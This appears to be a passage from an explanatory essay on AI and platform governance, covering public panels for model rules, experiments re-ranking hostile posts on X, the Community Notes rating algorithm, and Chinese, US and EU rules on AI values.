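There is also a case against giving a panel the final say. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues for giving communities real power over AI, but accepts that fields such as healthcare and criminal justice may need technical oversight and legal accountability. A developer may know about an attack or a safety problem that it can't safely describe to a panel of a thousand people. The panel is also unelected, and a thousand people who read English have no obvious right to bind everyone who uses the model. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* reports the view that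 participation needn't end in a complete transfer of ownership.

These are good reasons for experts to advise and perhaps to veto, but not for the experts to work for the developer. One of the three goals in the March 2026 description of the Model Spec is to maintain OpenAI's licence to operate. When the company turns down a popular proposal because of risk, outsiders can't easily tell whether it means a risk to the public or to itself.

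*Living constitutions* recommends that a deliberative body with delegated authority resolve conflicts and write the text with citizens' input. Somebody would have to appoint the first members, but a constitution can't authorize that before it exists. The village in Baum's example had the same difficulty in deciding who could vote. *Living constitutions* suggests that revision could help, because people who had no part in the first version can still change later ones.

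A developer could try this on a small scale without waiting for a law. It could let a panel set some of the defaults that users can override, where a bad decision is easy to reverse. For stricter rules, the developer could explain its objections to the panel, ask it to vote again, and let an outside body review any remaining refusal to follow the panel's vote. A second vote on tailored political content would show whether people still wanted it after considering the effect of ten million letters.

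## Deployed systems and government rules

Korinek and Balwit had to assume that Mark's feed polarised its users. Researchers have since tested real feeds, including some they re-ranked to reduce hostility between political parties. Governments have also begun to specify which values AI must respect, either by law or as a condition of buying it. The effects of these rules are harder to measure, because no government has applied its rules to some chatbots at random and compared them with the rest.

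### A score for political hostility

Platforms usually rank posts by how much engagement they expect, since likes and clicks are easy to count. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared this kind of ranking on Twitter with showing the newest posts first. Engagement ranking favoured posts that attacked the other political side, and the posts it chose made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their opponents.

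People don't necessarily want such posts. A study of X (formerly Twitter), quoted by 404 Media, found that posts from the accounts people followed reflected their professed values, while the posts the algorithm tended to amplify went against those values. If a user replies angrily to a politician, X counts the reply as engagement and shows the user more posts like the politician's.

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving the algorithm a different target, called a *societal objective function*. This is a score for something that matters to society, which software can try to raise or lower. Social scientists already have questionnaires and coding guides for many such things, and these are often precise enough to use as instructions for a language model.

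Jia and colleagues started from an existing measure of anti-democratic attitudes. It has eight parts:

- dislike of the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to mix with opponents
- biased judgement of politically charged facts

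The original measure describes people, so Jia and colleagues adapted it to rate how far a post would promote each attitude in its readers. A post gets 1 point for an attitude that is absent, 2 if it is present to some extent and 3 if it is strong. For dislike of the other party, for example, raters looked for name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration, and gave a post 1 point if it had neither, 2 if it had one and 3 if it had both. The total runs from 8 to 24, and the feed puts the highest-scoring posts at the bottom. When GPT-4 followed the same guide, its scores correlated at 0.75 with the human ones.

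Adding up the scores for each attitude gives them equal weight, which is a choice about values. A post that strongly supports violence and shows none of the other attitudes scores 10. A post that shows mild signs of four other attitudes scores 12, so the feed would place it below the post that supports violence. Most posts that support violence would also score on other attitudes, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. The score also doesn't account for whether hostility is deserved. An angry but accurate post about a party that tried to overturn an election could score highly.

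Jia and colleagues tested the idea on a mock website in March 2023. They showed American partisans 60 real political posts and then asked how they felt about the other party. In an experiment with 1,380 people, moving hostile posts to the bottom reduced animosity by 0.25 standard deviations, and replacing them with other posts reduced it by 0.20. In a second experiment, with 558 people and posts scored by GPT-4, moving hostile posts down again reduced animosity by 0.25. Participants didn't engage less with the re-ranked feeds or see them as a threat to free speech. But those in the first experiment spent only about seven minutes on average with a feed that somebody else had assembled, and answered the questions straight afterwards.

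### Re-ranking people's own feeds

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed, so the researchers didn't need X's permission. A language model checked each political post for the eight attitudes. If a post expressed at least four of them, the researchers counted it as hostile, and the extension could move it before the participant saw the feed.

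The 1,256 people who completed the study were Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. The extension left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts down for some participants and added them higher up for others, while two control groups kept their usual feeds. The table compares each treatment with its own control group. Both kinds of feeling are on scales from 0 to 100.

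| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Posts moved per person per day | 85 | 11 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using X | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Warmth changed by two points out of a hundred, which Piccardi and colleagues compare to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The 95% confidence interval for the first group runs from 0.15 to 4.06. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. The changes in anger and sadness appeared only while people were using X and were gone by the final survey. That survey took place the day after the experiment, so it can't show whether the warmth lasted any longer.

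Adding hostile posts raised exposure to them by only 23% but had about as much effect as removing nearly all of them. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, scored higher for hostility, which may explain the similar effect.

The effect on engagement is less certain. The 2024 preprint of the study by Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, or like and repost rates. ScienceBlog reports that in the version *Science* published in November 2025, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X. They also saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. In the preprint, this group's like rate was lower than the control group's (4.15% compared with 4.96%). We can therefore conclude little from the rates, but people who spend less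 time on X see fewer advertisements, which a company would notice.

This experiment is much better evidence than the mock website. For a week, people read posts that X had chosen for them on subjects they followed. About three quarters said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience, so it is unlikely that many gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

It still doesn't separate the effect of seeing less hostility from the effect of seeing less politics. Political posts made up 32% of what participants saw before the intervention, and a third of those were hostile. If ordinary posts filled the gaps in their usual proportions, removing 91% of the hostile ones would have cut the political share to about 25%. Some of the extra warmth may therefore come from seeing fewer political posts of any kind. A comparison group that lost an equal number of civil political posts would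 separate the two effects.

The extension also changed what participants read without changing what anyone wrote. If X demoted hostile posts for everybody, politicians and activists who write them would reach fewer people. They might become more polite, or they might find insults that the language model doesn't recognise. A study of individual volunteers can't predict which, because it doesn't show how people write when everyone's feed changes.

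Simply turning the algorithm off seems to have less effect. La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador* describes an experiment published in *Nature* in February 2026, in which 4,965 American users of X used either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues, but those who switched away from it didn't shift the other way. Neither change significantly affected hostility between parties. The researchers suggest that people using the algorithmic feed had begun to follow conservative activists, and that many kept following them after it was turned off.

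These results are compatible with those of Piccardi and colleagues, who changed the position of only one kind of post. Switching to chronological order changes the whole feed at once, including the share of news, jokes and posts from strangers, and some of the effects may cancel out. Targeting hostile posts directly seems better for a platform that wants to reduce hostility. But then somebody has to define hostility, and the company that owns the feed could define it to include criticism of the company.

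### Notes that opponents accept

Demoting hostile posts does not affect politely worded falsehoods. X's Community Notes programme lets users write short corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes the programme's central principle as cross-partisan support, which is meant to stop any one ideological group from taking over. *Community Notes* (2025) explains that Meta has based its own programme on X's.

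The algorithm predicts how rater u will rate note n with the formula

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's slant is fₙ. The software infers both from patterns in the ratings, without asking anyone about politics. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for leniency and viewpoint. X shows the note to the public if iₙ is at least 0.4.

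The software looks for the values that best predict all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalties as 0.15 for the two i terms and 0.03 for the two f terms. Because the penalty on viewpoint is smaller, the software tends to attribute ratings to viewpoint, when viewpoint could explain them, before attributing them to the note's helpfulness.

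Suppose 20 people rate three notes, scoring 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful. Sixteen raters have a viewpoint of −1, which we'll call left, and four have a viewpoint of +1. All raters are equally lenient, and μ is 0.2.

| Note | Left raters who find it helpful | Right raters who find it helpful | All raters | iₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 0.25 | No |
| B | 12 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.45 | Yes |
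| C | 16 of 16 | 2 of 4 | 90% | 0.45 | Yes |

Without the penalties, iₙ would be the midpoint of the two groups' approval rates minus μ. For A this is (1 + 0)/2 − 0.2 = 0.30, and for B and C it is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. Applying the penalties once per rating reduces these to the figures in the table. (The real software estimates the raters' numbers at the same time as the notes'.)

A simple vote would put A ahead of B, because left raters outnumber right raters four to one. The algorithm prevents the larger group from winning by numbers alone. But X doesn't strictly require both sides to agree. Half of the right raters rejected note C, and unanimous support on the left made up for that. The group-aware consensus that Huang and colleagues used for their public constitution instead multiplies the two sides' approval rates, which would put B ahead of C by 0.56 to 0.50.

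X's algorithm uses a single viewpoint dimension to avoid fitting noise in the data, although *Two Fault Lines* reports that X expects to add more dimensions as the data grow. Until then, the algorithm, like the group-aware consensus, can overlook a minority whose members are spread evenly across left and right.

The algorithm measures agreement rather than truth, so Note A may be the most accurate of the three and still stay hidden as long as one side rejects it. *Community Notes* cites emerging evidence that, at least in some domains, the notes that raters find helpful also tend to be accurate. That is encouraging about the notes that appear, but it doesn't cover accurate notes that stay hidden. The paper also points out that this kind of algorithm can't correct biases of omission, since raters have nothing to vote on if no contributor checks a false post.

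The voting also takes time, and a false post can reach most of its readers before the note appears. Language models can speed up the writing. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examined AI-written notes and scored them with the same algorithm. But a note written in seconds still has to wait for ratings from people who usually disagree with each other. Using AI raters would be faster, though it would remove the main reason to trust the result.

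Raters also have some reason not to be candid. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that X classifies a note as not helpful if iₙ falls below −0.05, and may count this against the author and everyone who rated the note helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* gives the cut-off as −0.08. The penalty discourages careless ratings and organised manipulation, but it could also teach careful raters to guess what other people will accept. In that case, some of the agreement the algorithm detects would be agreement about what is popular.

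Outsiders can check how Community Notes works because X publishes the code and the ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and got the same status as X for 99.7% of the notes. X chooses the threshold, but a contributor who thinks 0.4 is too high can find out which notes would appear at 0.3.

### Values that governments choose

China regulates the values of generative AI most directly. Its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers and users to respect social mores, ethics and morality and to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values" (ETO AGORA's English copy). According to Article 1, the measures are meant to promote the healthy development of the technology, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations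 (Digital Policy Alert's unofficial translation).

The official list of core socialist values has twelve entries, including democracy, freedom, equality, the rule of law, harmony and patriotism. Few people anywhere would reject the whole list, but people can endorse the same word and still disagree about what it means, as the PRISM participants who all asked for truthfulness showed. In China the government decides what the words mean. The measures also prohibit content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, so a chatbot can't treat "democracy" as a reason for replacing the ruling party.

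A defender of the rules could reply that somebody has to choose, and that a national government has a better claim to do so than a few software companies in California. This is a fair point against the companies, but it is less persuasive as an answer to Chinese citizens who disagree with the official interpretation, because the same rules limit their ability to argue for another one.

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July, directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The stated reason is that Americans will depend on AI for learning and information, and that ideological bias can distort what it tells them. The order describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most pervasive and destructive of these ideologies.

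The order doesn't restrict what other customers buy. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes a passage saying that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace but must not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. According to Akin's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the budget office had 120 days to issue guidance, and agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures. On that timetable, the rules would have reached contracts by about February 2026. A supplier might still change the model it sells to everyone, since maintaining a separate government version costs money.

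Critics doubt that the order is neutral. Brookings asks whether it is an invitation to discriminate, and contrasts it with the AI order in which President Biden warned that irresponsible systems "reproduced and intensified existing inequities". The order names one ideology as the main danger, which makes it harder to present the policy as impartial. But an agency that uses a chatbot to answer questions about history or medicine has good reason to require accurate answers, and that part of the order would be reasonable under any president.

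The hard cases are those where people disagree about which answer is distorted. ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) summarises the developer's duty as not *intentionally* encoding partisan or ideological judgements. Suppose a developer's hiring tool unintentionally learned racial bias from old résumés. Any correction would be deliberate, so a rule about intentions could discourage the developer from fixing the bias without prohibiting the bias itself. The developer would say that the correction makes the tool more accurate, and the agency would have to decide whether it agreed.

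It would also need a test of neutrality. A single questionnaire wouldn't be enough, since Khan and colleagues found that a model's answers can change with the format. A model that declined to give opinions might always pass, even if it favoured one side when summarising the news.

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 aims to promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the EU mostly avoids specifying which values AI systems should follow. The Act bans some practices, including manipulation that causes significant harm and certain kinds of social scoring. It sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, including which groups of people are likely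 to be affected.

This comes closer to societal alignment than the other two approaches, because it protects people who never use the system. An applicant rejected by Ted's tool has rights under the Act even though Ted's employer is the customer. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services, including recommendation algorithms, pose to fundamental rights and civic debate. Experiments like the one on X could supply evidence for those assessments.

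Rights can conflict, however. The Charter protects both freedom of expression and human dignity, so the two people who disagreed about a demeaning forum post could each cite it. Someone also has to convert rights into technical requirements. Under the AI Act, standards bodies do much of this work, and companies usually have more technical experts there than job applicants and others affected by AI systems do. Businesses complain about the cost of compliance. The Act's duties take effect in stages, and the most important ones, for high-risk systems, come last and so have the shortest record.

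Researchers cannot easily tell how much any of these rules has changed what models do. Comparing a Chinese chatbot with an American one mixes the effect of the law with differences in language, training data and the developers' own opinions. China's measures allow a better comparison because they exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the mainland public. Researchers could put the same questions to a company's mainland service and to a version of the same model released only abroad. For the American order, they could compare models from before and after July 2025, but developers change many things between versions, and some may have altered their models for political or commercial reasons before any agency asked them to.

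A company that sells a chatbot worldwide can make a different version for each set of government rules, or one version cautious enough to satisfy them all. Either way, users in Kenya or Peru may end up with a chatbot whose limits reflect Chinese, American or EU rules they had no say in.
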